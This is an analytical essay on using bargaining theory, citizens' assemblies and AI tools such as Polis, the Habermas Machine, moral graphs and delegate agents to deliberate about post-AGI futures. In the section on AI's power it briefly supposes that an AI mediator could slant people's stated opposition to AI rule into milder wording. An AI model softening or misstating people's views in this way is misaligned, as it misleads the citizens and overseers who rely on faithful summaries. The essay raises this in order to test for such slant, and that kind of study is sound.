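In the example of Earth and space, he might have an equal chance of ending up on either side. If he maximised the average number of points, the ban on digital minds would be certain, and A would get 90 points and B 40. If he wanted to protect whichever side did worse, the chance of a ban would be about 55%. If he maximised the average but guaranteed each side at least 50 points, which is closest to what most student groups chose, the chance would be 80%. These calculations assume that a point is worth the same to both sides, which Nash's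 rule doesn't require. Participants would probably also find it much harder to set aside their convictions than their salaries.

### How far plenty would help

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Eric Drexler argues that AI could make such bargains much easier by making everyone rich. He calls the result "Paretotopia", a range of futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. He assumes that people value resources roughly logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth about as much as the one before.

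Suppose two countries each own half of everything. If total resources grow by 50% and one country takes 90% of the new total, the other is left with 30% of what it had. If resources instead grow a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other country with 200 times what it had.

Taking everything also becomes less tempting. An equal share of the thousandfold total gives each country about ten doublings of its starting wealth, and taking everything would add only one more. If a failed attempt left a country with no gain, it would have to be about 91% sure of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. War could leave it with much less than it started with, so it would need to be even more certain.

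This supports the hope, which Finnveden and Karnofsky share, that a good enough picture of success could persuade rivals to cooperate. That would only work if the rivals believed in the thousandfold growth before they started fighting. A 2024 written version of the argument, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, states this condition explicitly. Drexler admits that governments do not yet seriously discuss growth on this scale. He would have experts from rival countries informally draft agreements that leaders could use once the change was obvious.

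The "Stratified Utopia" proposal in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* would extend this kind of deal to ideals. People who care about family, parties and sacred places mostly want things on or near the Earth. Others want as much happiness or knowledge as possible, wherever in the universe it is, so distant galaxies would suit them just as well. If the first group got the nearby region and the second got the rest, each might get about 99% of what it wanted. The swap of Earth for space in the worked example is a small version of this.

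However, some wants don't shrink when people get rich. Only one person can be the most admired in a town, no matter how wealthy everyone becomes. Drexler proposes keeping everyone's relative position while making them all much richer. The billionaires would build starships, and the global poor would have only orbital spacecraft. That might reassure the billionaires, but a person who now cleans their offices may not want her great-grandchildren to stay at the bottom, even if they are much richer than she is.

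Some people might also value each extra galaxy as much as the last, perhaps because each could hold more of the beings they want to create. For them, half of everything is only half as good as everything, so the logarithmic argument doesn't apply. A's wish for a universe without digital minds isn't about resources, and growth could make that dispute worse because a richer B could create far more digital minds.

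### Threats and unequal power

Forethought nevertheless thinks the most likely way to a mostly great future is for some people to converge on good values and then trade or compromise with the rest. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* explains how threats could prevent this. A group might commit to producing something others find terrible unless they hand over more resources. If the others refused, the group might carry out the threat, and the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing.

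Threats work by lowering the other side's disagreement point. In the worked example, suppose B could credibly threaten that, if the talks failed, it would create digital minds in a way that A would find 20 points worse than the original no-deal outcome. A's disagreement point would fall from zero to −20, and under Nash's rule the chance of a ban would fall from 65% to about 48%, so B would gain without offering anything. The 1950 version of the theory excludes this case by assuming that neither side can harm the other without consent. Nash added threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail.

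Organisers of a citizens' exercise can at least control what happens in the exercise if participants fail to agree. They could announce that a lottery will then decide each issue, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer did with incomes, and refuse to record any deal that someone accepted under threat. This would help them learn what people might agree to on fair terms, but not what a government or company would accept if it expected to control the most advanced AI, since it would do far better without a deal than in a lottery.

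For now, rivals may be uncertain enough to make a deal. A March 2026 comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that the United States and China don't know which of them will win the race, so both would gain from an agreement that guaranteed each some influence. Their uncertainty is something like a natural veil of ignorance, but it will end as soon as one of them pulls ahead. The post's author sees benefits in keeping two systems, which would allow comparison and moral trade. The commenter worries that two systems would take war and threats into space, and would prefer a single AI that both countries built together.

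Unequal power can also block trade, because a majority may ban what a minority values most and see no reason to negotiate. Forethought compares this to the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who cares only about pleasure might regard as a ban on the best goods money can buy. Many people will think the drug ban is right, and A's supporters would say the same about a ban on digital minds.

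### The right to leave

People who can't agree on one society, such as the nurse and the farmer, could live in separate ones and keep the right to leave. This right also affects bargaining within each community, because members can leave if they don't get what they ask for. A young man in the farmer's valley can bargain for shorter hours if he would keep his income after leaving. If he would lose his income, his home and all contact with his family, he has little to bargain with, even though he is allowed to leave.

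*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that someone has to enforce this right, and that the enforcer might have to restrain AI systems or owners far more powerful than the person who wants to leave. People would also disagree about when to intervene. If the valley taught its children that machines were evil and never showed them a city, some would see this as part of raising children and others as a way to stop them leaving. Over time, the communities that grew fastest or advertised best could absorb the rest without forcing anyone to join. If the alternative society were around another star, it might change beyond recognition before a traveller arrived.

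Separate communities don't resolve A's objection to digital minds either, because leaving a society that creates them would not stop it from doing so. Organisers could therefore ask each participant which practices she would tolerate in a community she never had to visit. They could then tell which wishes a right to leave can satisfy and which would require bargaining.

### Bargaining with nothing at stake

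Hypothetical bias can distort concessions as well as survey answers. A participant may drop a demand for a ban on digital minds because the other negotiator seems nice, or refuse every offer because holding firm impresses the group and has no real consequences.

A budget of points helps a little, because every point a participant spends on Earth is one she can't spend on space. But the points show only how she weighs the issues against each other, not how much she cares about the whole subject. Adding them up also assumes that the issues are independent, as Nash assumes of Bill and Jack's goods, but A's supporters might find a low-tech Earth worthless if digital minds ruled everything around it.

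Organisers can check the points by offering people a few direct choices. Someone who gives a low-tech Earth 30 points and the ban 60 should be equally happy with a low-tech Earth for certain or a coin toss for the ban. If she answers that nobody should toss a coin over such a thing, her 60 points don't measure the risks she would accept, as Nash's rule requires. Organisers would then do better to record the ban as something she won't trade than to give it more points.

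Experimenters could use small payments to test whether ordinary people can find trades and whether they exaggerate. They could tell a participant that Earth is worth $3 to him and space $1, then pay him according to the deal he reaches. But the experimenter would have chosen what the participants wanted. To learn about their own ideals, organisers could give each pair $100 to divide among causes related to the dispute, such as protecting wild land, exploring space, and research on whether software can suffer. If the pair failed to agree, the causes would get nothing.

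The money would be real, so conceding would mean giving up funds for a cause one favors. But the sum is far too small to affect the future, and people might give to whichever cause made them feel generous. The test is most informative when the donation contradicts how a person allocated their points. If a woman puts 60 points on digital minds but lets the whole $100 go to wild land, someone should ask her why.

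It would also help to collect the points confidentially, before explaining how they will affect the outcome. Participants would then have less reason to exaggerate and less idea how to. The organisers could later publish the points, the fallback and the rejected offers along with the final deal. A reader who thought the fallback unfair could work out what the same people might have agreed to under a different one.

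## Using AI to run, enlarge or simulate deliberation

If 50 million adults met in groups of ten to discuss life after the singularity, they would need five million facilitators, and somebody would have to read what every group wrote. Citizens' assemblies avoid this problem by inviting only a few hundred people. Software could include many more by sorting their opinions, drafting statements they might agree on, or speaking in their place. But it would save effort partly by removing some of the listening and rethinking that make deliberation different from a poll.

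### Sorting thousands of opinions

Polis is free software that replaces conversation with votes on short statements. An organiser writes the first statements, such as "Nobody should need a job in order to eat". Participants see one at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can add their own, in up to 140 characters, for others to vote on. Taiwan used Polis to consult the public on how to regulate Uber, and *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) collected data from 271 Polis consultations around the world.

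The software then sorts people by how they voted. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes the steps. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses a statistical technique that was not designed for yes-or-no answers to turn each person's votes into a point on a two-dimensional map, and groups nearby points into clusters.

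Polis also looks for statements that every cluster supports. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software, calls its score "group informed consensus". For each cluster, the software calculates

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the clusters. The added numbers prevent a handful of votes from counting as certainty. If only two people in a cluster have voted and both agree, the cluster contributes 3/4 instead of 1. The following figures are invented.

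| Statement | Cluster 1 (98 votes) | Cluster 2 (48 votes) | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should need a job in order to eat | 79 agree: 80/100 = 0.80 | 29 agree: 30/50 = 0.60 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Nobody should have to work | 97 agree: 98/100 = 0.98 | 9 agree: 10/50 = 0.20 | 73% | 0.20 |

An ordinary poll would show the two statements as about equally popular. The score separates them because most of cluster 2 rejects the second. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) connects this approach to "bridging", favouring whatever people in different camps approve of. Bridging can also favour platitudes. "People should be happy" would score close to 1 without settling anything. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) warns that the statements with the widest approval may be less relevant.

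The clusters depend partly on the software. It sorts participants into between two and five groups, so even a like-minded public will normally appear divided. It also builds each grouping on the previous one as votes come in. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from 112 consultations without this carry-over, the number of groups changed in 42 of them, though Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. The number of groups affects a statement's score. If 60% of a cluster supports a statement, the cluster contributes about 0.6 to the score. If the software splits that cluster into equal halves, one unanimously in favour and one with 20% support, the two together contribute only about 0.2, even though no votes have changed.

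The software also chooses which statements people see. In the 119 consultations that Gelauff analysed closely, the median number of statements was 128, and the median number of votes per participant was about 32. Since 2018, except between early 2025 and July 2026, when a bug disabled it, a formula has favoured statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone opposed, if both are equally good at separating the clusters. If a compulsory short working week got a few early votes against it, the software might rarely show it again, and the farmer might not get a chance to support it.

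People using the Polis software can't answer one another, so they aren't exchanging reasons. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues therefore go too far in *Polis* (2021) when they present it as proof that deliberation can grow beyond small groups meeting in person. Polis is closer to a poll whose respondents help write the questions, which is still useful because participants can raise what the organisers left out. Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran five Polis consultations with more than 5,000 people alongside its meetings. For a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan, described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), organisers first collected opinions through Polis. Moderators then invited people from different opinion groups to explain their reasons in a discussion.

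Collective dialogues are a little closer to conversation. Participants answer an open question in their own words and then vote on a sample of other people's answers. Software estimates how each participant would have voted on the rest. On Remesh, a commercial platform for such dialogues, organisers usually define the groups beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians. An answer's bridging score is its approval in the group that likes it least, so the two statements in the table would score roughly 0.6 and 0.2.

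The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, uses this format in its Global Dialogues, which bring together about a thousand people at a time from dozens of countries. Topics in 2025 included trust in AI and emotional attachment to chatbots, which participants could judge from experience. The same format could be used to ask who should own the machines, and would reach people whom the American polls leave out. But a participant who reads twenty strangers' answers in an hour learns what they think without having to defend her own view.

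### A machine that drafts common ground

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a system that writes statements for people who disagree (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that in a fair discussion the better argument should prevail. It works as follows:

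1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, with reasons.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the most promising candidates.
5. The members rank these themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
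6. Each member writes a critique of it. The models use the critiques to draft and rank revised statements, and the members vote again.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats each of the others wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of these chains of victories.

Suppose five people rank three statements about work: (A) nobody should have to work, (B) nobody should need a job to live, but everyone who wants useful work should be able to find it, and (C) every adult should work. Two people rank them A, B, C. Two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person ranks B first, but B wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C.

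Now suppose the model wrongly predicts that one person who wants a duty to work would rank the candidates C, A, B. Then A beats B by three to two and also beats C, so A wins. This one error about a person's second choice has changed the result. The members can correct it in their own vote, but only if B is still among the candidates they see.

In the British trials, groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. 56% of the time, they preferred the machine's statements to those written by people the researchers asked to act as mediators. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority somewhat more weight.

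These trials used language models that are now several generations old, so a current system would probably write better drafts. The tiny size of the groups is a more lasting limitation. The designers have since suggested that 1,000 people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, then among the ten resulting clusters. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level, an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions that nobody can check.

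However, minority views could disappear as the tables' statements are combined. If each table's statement kept only what a majority there supported, a view held by 30% of people would survive at about one table in 20, and would almost certainly be gone after the next round. To prevent this, tables would have to pass on their disagreements as well as their agreements. The disagreements may be more useful than the agreements when the question is what society people want.

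### Asking which value is wiser

The Habermas Machine looks for words that people can accept, whatever their reasons. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman wanted to collect the reasons. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they describe moral graph elicitation, which starts from a specific situation and asks what someone should pay attention to in it. Applied to work, it might go like this:

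1. A chatbot describes a woman whose job a machine has taken over and who asks how to spend her days. It then asks each participant what a good adviser would attend to.
2. The chatbot questions the participant until it can write the underlying value on a card. The nurse's card might be about noticing what the woman does when nobody gives her orders, and the farmer's about noticing who would miss her help.
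3. The software merges cards that describe the same value.
4. Other participants read a story about someone who used to go by one card and now goes by another. They say whether that person has become wiser.
5. If enough of them say yes, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation. The values that the arrows lead to are the ones participants consider wisest there.

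The result is a graph whose points are values. It can give different answers for different situations, so the nurse's value might be preferred for a woman of 60 and the farmer's for a man of 20. It would also show that the nurse rejects compulsory work for the sake of freedom and her neighbour rejects it out of fairness.

In a trial with 500 Americans, the situations were questions people might put to a chatbot, including a request for advice about an abortion. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. Values from women who had sought advice about an abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had programmed the software to treat them as experts.

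That finding is encouraging about abortion but less so about life after the singularity, because nobody has lived through it and learned a better value from it. Participants would be judging stories that a language model had written. A man who stops caring about being useful could seem wise in a well-told story and depressed in a flatter one. Organisers could at least have several people write the stories and check whether participants' judgments still produce the same arrows.

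### Agents that speak for absent people

All these methods need people to turn up and write something. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent does this for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At set intervals, it looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user, and submits an opinion in the user's name. It can also propose a group statement, and it ranks everyone's proposals. The website uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings, and recalculates the winning statement whenever anything changes. Users can correct their agents at any time.

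By May 2026, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing users on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 means practically the same text. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The size of the gap in similarity is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who chose to be interviewed may have differed from the rest. Low and colleagues suspect, reasonably, that opinions reflected the model's default view of a topic when the notes contained nothing relevant.

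Few people have told an agent whether they think digital minds should have the vote, so its notes on its user would usually contain nothing on the subject. A thousand agents representing different people might then give nearly the same opinion.

Users could catch this by making corrections, but of 91 users whose agents ran on the website's own system, only eight had ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, but many had probably never looked, even though the website emailed them every week about something their agent had done.

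Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. A statement tends to be vague if every agent recognises it as its own, and it loses supporters if it names who must do what by when. When the researchers told a model to be specific, both judges rated its statements as easier to act on than those of the working website. But one judge rated them as more representative of the agents than a plain summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other did so in 87%. Because the judges differed so much, the users themselves would have to decide which statement represents them.

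Google DeepMind tried a larger version in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). One language model wrote life stories for invented Americans, in proportions that matched the population. An agent interviewed each invented person and then spoke for them in a group, one message per round, while another agent drafted and redrafted a policy on governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. Real citizens would be unlikely to agree so quickly, and this is the study's clearest sign that simulated citizens can agree too easily.

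The researchers then made disagreement unavoidable by having agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as four ways to protect privacy. They ran 5,947 of these discussions and varied the agents' instructions at random. An agent pulled the final budget closer to what the invented person it represented wanted if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its demands in numbers or spoke later in the round. Of the five underlying models tested, Anthropic's Claude had the most influence and Mistral's had the least. A citizen could therefore gain influence by paying for a better agent or telling it to be stubborn. Organisers could limit the length of messages, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model.

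In a final experiment, 746 real people took part in three processes. They argued in person with four AI agents, sent an agent to argue for them, or gave an interview to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of ten for arguing in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the interview. Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person. That figure depends on the questionnaire, as the same calculation gives about 58% for the direct comparison of the three processes and 40% for ratings that people gave along the way.

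None of these figures measures how closely an agent matched its person. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but most of them had only a short interview to compare it with. The study also didn't include a human-only group. When the researchers asked people to imagine one, half said they would prefer it to sending an agent.

### Checking a simulated citizen

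Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). The predictions matched people's answers 85% as well as the same people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, which is far better than guessing from someone's age and party. James Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT little more than such characteristics (*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024). They found that the average answers looked realistic, but that individual answers varied too little and small changes in wording altered the results.

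Predicting someone's answer to a survey is different from predicting what she will think after a weekend of discussion. In an earlier example, 20 people in every 100 stopped opposing a world without work during an assembly and five started. A simulation that repeated everyone's first answer would be right about 75 people in 100 but would miss the 15-point fall in opposition, which is the kind of change the assembly was held to find. Researchers who test simulated deliberation should therefore report how well it predicts changes of mind. Anthis and colleagues also cite research in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated, so a simulation may produce changes of mind that no human group would show.

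A fair test would require researchers to publish the agents' predictions before a real assembly meets, because the models' training data may include the results of past assemblies. Researchers could do this for assemblies on scam advertising or chatbots. For post-singularity societies, there is no human deliberation to compare with, and accurate predictions about scam advertising would be weak evidence that the agents can predict what people would conclude about those societies. People know what fraud is like, and the millions of texts from which the models learned reflect that knowledge, but much of the material in them about life after the singularity is science fiction and essays by people in the technology industry.

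The best available check on simulated deliberation would be to hold a human assembly. Organisers could interview 200 people, let them deliberate about a society in 2080, and see whether agents built from the interviews changed their views as the people did. If so, organisers would still need a human assembly for the first result, but the agents could help extend it to closely related questions that would be too expensive to test with people, such as fifty different wordings of the duty to work.

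Adding more agents helps less than it seems to, because agents that share a model share its errors, much as members of a discussion group grow alike. By the formula for grouped answers, if the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.05, a million agents provide about as much information as 20 independent people (1 / 0.05). A report that "a million simulated citizens" had chosen a society could include a very small margin of error and still be completely wrong.

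### What people lose when AI does the work

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, thinks even an accurate simulation would not serve the purpose of deliberation. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that assemblies train people in skills such as examining their own values, listening, tolerating conflict and imagining alternatives, and that these skills weaken without practice. They judge a tool by how well people perform once it is taken away. If people do worse, the tool was replacing the skill. An abacus strengthens the skill, because people who learned arithmetic on one can still do sums without it.

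By this standard, they welcome translation. An assembly of 40 people in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages, with AI summaries that facilitators checked. They also like a Japanese tool that questions participants about their own views before they talk, although one of its developers warns that such a tool can give people words that only feel like their own. They reject agents that argue on people's behalf, and they doubt that the Habermas Machine's process is deliberation, since its participants never meet. They also object to using AI to play absent people instead of hearing from people with first-hand experience. Their example is the Irish assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the abortion laws was one of the most consequential moments.

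Their warning about imagination is most relevant when people deliberate about future societies. If participants each ask a chatbot what life might be like in 2080, they will all get fluent answers. The group may then discuss only three or four standard futures and believe it has considered every possibility. The near-identical opinions on Habermolt suggest this worry is realistic.

The evidence that people lose skills is weaker. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading performed worse once it was removed. Facilitators have also told them that participants lose energy when AI takes over sorting ideas. Neither shows that using AI in an assembly makes citizens worse at deliberating afterwards, and Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they often have to reason about a tool's likely effects. A trial could settle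 some of this by giving randomly chosen groups an AI summary on the first day, taking it away on the second and comparing how well they manage with the other groups.

Organisers who mainly want to know what people want might accept some loss of civic training in return for reaching more of them. Without an agent, most people would have no part in the process, since they wouldn't have a seat in an assembly either. This argument is fair for Polis or a collective dialogue but weaker for agents, because a considered judgement is a view that a person holds. If the nurse's agent spends a week debating and accepts a ten-hour duty to work, the nurse herself has heard none of the reasons and may disagree with the conclusion. In the DeepMind study, people did change their own budgets after an agent had spoken for them, by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 when they argued in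 person. But some of this change would have occurred if they had just answered the same question twice, and the study had no group that did only that.

Chwalisz and colleagues also worry that assemblies relying on models from a few companies could stop working if prices rose or a government cut off access. They would prefer public or open models, even if the results were worse at first.

### When the question is how much power AI should have

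Dependence on a few companies is a bigger problem when an assembly discusses those companies. In the sample society from earlier, participants choose between an AI system that makes the major public decisions and elected people who make them with advice from AI. If an AI mediator drafts the statement on that question, its developer has an interest in the answer. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and all eight researchers who wrote the study on pluralistic agents were affiliated with it. Participants in that study divided budgets for AI safety through agents that ran on Google's model. OpenAI funded the early work on moral graphs. None of this shows that the results are slanted, but a citizen who distrusts AI companies has good reason to ask whether they are.

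A slant could arise without anyone intending it. A company might train its model to be polite about AI, and the model might then turn "I never want to be ruled by a machine" into "participants stressed the importance of human oversight". The second sentence is compatible with an AI government that has a human inspector. A slant could also enter through the candidate statements the model drafts or through its predictions of how people will rank them.

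According to Anthis and colleagues, one advantage of agents is that they can join discussions that rely on information companies and governments can't readily share. For questions about AI's power, this would be a serious weakness. The nurse's agent would receive facts about an AI system that she isn't allowed to see, chosen by the company that made the system, and would then tell her that she ought to be satisfied.

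A good experience with the mediator could also change the answer, as trying a chatbot may have done in the 2023 forum. People who have just had a fair and pleasant discussion led by an AI may become more willing to put AI in charge of other things. Mediating between five people is poor evidence about governing a country, though the change of mind might still be a sensible response to experience. People who distrust AI may also decline to take part. In the DeepMind study, participants with positive attitudes to AI were more satisfied with all three processes.

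Organisers can test the drafts for a slant by giving the same opinions to models from several companies. They can also replace "AI system" with "foreign government" in every opinion and see whether the drafts become harsher. Neither test is conclusive, because people may really object more to a foreign government than to an AI, and all the models may lean the same way. On Habermolt, agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were as similar to one another as those on the website's system.

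Human-run groups provide a better comparison. Organisers could randomly assign participants to AI or human mediators and compare their final views on AI's role. With 300 people in each condition, split into groups of 12, and a within-group correlation of 0.05, a gap between the conditions would have to reach about ten percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. A test of that size would detect a strong slant but miss a slight one that could still decide a close vote. It would be safer to let AI translate and take notes throughout but have people do the drafting on AI's role.

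## What the results can and cannot show about values

Suppose 100 people, chosen by lot, spend four weekends discussing a society in 2080 where machines do nearly all the work. They then vote 70 to 30, by secret ballot, for a society in which humans still make all major decisions. A newspaper could report this result as any of four claims, each needing more support than the one before: that these people want human rule, that the public would want it if informed, that people have consented to it, or that it would be good.

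### Four claims from one vote

To say what the members now want, organisers mainly need to know that the members understood the choice and voted freely. The result also depends on the options on the ballot. If the only alternative was an AI system that decides everything, the 70 may include people who would let AI set hospital budgets as long as humans decided about war. If members bargained before voting, the result also depends on what each side would have got without a deal.

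A claim about the informed public needs a sample that resembles the public. With 100 members, the 90% margin of error is about 7.5 points, or about 9 if views within each discussion group became slightly more alike, so chance in selecting the members is unlikely to explain the majority. But the margin doesn't account for the people who ignored the invitation or for all 100 members reading the same briefing.

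Consent is different from wanting. A woman may want her neighbour to borrow her car, but he can't take it until she says yes. The philosopher David Enoch quotes a remark that consent turns "a theft into a gift", and suggests that it may have to be free, autonomous and informed to do this. The 70 have consented to human rule only if they knew that their votes would authorise something. The 30 have at most consented to the voting rule, and nobody outside the room has consented to anything. A referendum would come closer to public consent, though its losers would also have accepted only the procedure.

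Concluding that human rule would be good requires an added moral premise. This could be, for example, that people's lives go better when they get what they would want if informed, or that informed people tend to be right about what is good. People may also have a right to govern themselves badly, but that right would make human rule legitimate without making it good.

### Testing whether a result reflects a value

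A value is a lasting reason for a person's choices, so the person should still hold it months later, when somebody describes the choice differently, and when they face a new decision. Organisers can check this with four tests. The results in the table are invented.

| Test | What organisers do | Result for the vote on human rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ask the same members again a year later | 64 of 100 still want it |
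| Reversed framing | Ask a similar assembly to imagine that AI already makes the major decisions, and whether humans should take them back | 40 of 100 would take them back |
| Other assemblies | Hold four more, with other facilitators and briefings | 64, 75, 58 and 68 in favour |
| New cases | Collect the reasons of the 70, then ask about cases nobody discussed | A stranger who has read only the reasons predicts 55 of their 70 answers |

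The effect of a good mood or a wish to please new friends on people's answers should fade within a year. Organisers should ask those who have changed their minds why, because they may have learned something new or may no longer remember why they voted as they did. People may also return to their earlier views because they have forgotten the facts, in which case they could reread the briefing and answer again.

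A lasting view can still have dubious origins, however. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval may be sincere and well-founded, but the fact that it has lasted doesn't show that free discussion produced it.

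The reversed framing applies the reversal test to government. Both versions must give the AI the same record. If only the reversed version mentions forty years of good decisions, people may support the AI because of its record and not because it is already in charge. With equal records, the 30-point gap between the two assemblies is well beyond the roughly 13 points that chance could easily produce. About 40 people in 100 seem to want human rule from either starting point, while another 30 would keep whichever arrangement they had. Some of the 30 may have good reason to avoid the upheaval of changing governments, but that is a reason to keep any working government, whether human or AI.

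Holding more assemblies shows how much the organisers' choices affect the vote. The five votes average 67, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 points. Chance alone would produce nearly as much spread, so the briefings seem to have had little effect. If the votes had been 70, 35, 82, 48 and 60, the standard deviation would have been about 18 points, and the first assembly's 70 would reflect its briefing more than the public's views. The test is only worthwhile if the briefings really differ, so an advocate of AI government should write at least one of them.

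Asking about new cases draws on reflective equilibrium, a technique from Rawls. In *The Original Position* (1973), Ronald Dworkin describes it as a search for principles that explain the judgements people are sure of and can guide them where they are unsure. When a principle and a judgement conflict, people may revise either one.

If a member says that people should govern themselves even if AI would do it better, organisers can ask her about a panel of human experts who govern well but whom nobody can vote out. If she accepts the panel, self-government was probably not her reason. A member who objects to companies owning the AI should reconsider if every citizen owns an equal share of it, and one who fears mistakes should reconsider if the AI makes fewer than ministers do. Predicting 55 of 70 answers is much better than the 35 that coin tosses would get on yes-or-no questions, so most members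 seem to be using the reasons they gave.

Dworkin adds that a principle must appeal to people in its own right as well as fit their judgements. If someone's judgements served only to keep one class in power, that would discredit them. Members who want humans in charge simply because humans are in charge now could answer every new case consistently and still be open to this objection. The "humanity forever" view offers them a better reason, which is the fear of an empty future. Supporters of what *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* calls the "Worthy Successor" idea would dispute that, but the two sides could then debate the reason itself.

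With these results, organisers could report a stable majority for human rule among people who live under it now, but not that 70% value it for its own sake.

### What people would want if they knew more

Some theorists would disregard the vote and ask what people would want under better conditions. The best-known version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposes this as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, roughly what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would work this out from knowledge of people's minds, then act where those wishes agreed.

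Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation of a person's wishes can go wrong or lose authority. "Spread" means nobody can predict what she would want. "Muddle" means her wishes contradict one another, as when someone insists that humans make the decisions but would be furious with any minister who ignored the AI's advice. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person she is now.

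A majority vote would not settle the matter. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, clear preference of 10%, so a 70–30 vote could be overturned if the 30% cared much more. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with it, but should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. The assembly's vote would therefore carry more weight as a refusal to hand power to machines than as a demand that humans decide everything forever.

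Using this method on these voters is difficult because they have just said that they don't want an AI to make the major decisions. Yudkowsky allows the process to rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes require it, so the AI could conclude that it should stand down. But the 70 would have to trust the AI's own calculation of whether it should.

Yudkowsky is much stricter about humans who claim to know what others really want. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere in other people's lives. Organisers should follow this rule too. They can correct a member's factual mistake, such as one about where the diamond is, but shouldn't change her vote to match what they think a wiser version of her would say.

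### Where reflection leads

The long reflection would leave the thinking to people. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a stable state in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a good life and a flourishing society would be. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted the idea. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which humanity first secures its long-term potential and then takes its time to choose among the futures open to it. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

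*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* objects that a long reflection would be very hard to reach and sustain, because many people would have to give up short-term gains, perhaps from new technologies, while humanity deliberated. Some choices made beforehand might also be irreversible. People may be able to repair environmental damage, but perhaps not undo a redesign of human beings. A society that postponed every large experiment would also miss experience that discussion can't replace.

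Even if people reflected for long enough, they might not all reach the same views. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from one spot and have gone ten metres in different directions. They are still close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. People would also have to decide how to reflect, for instance how much weight to give to simple theories over strong intuitions, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, but people would still have to choose among these methods themselves.

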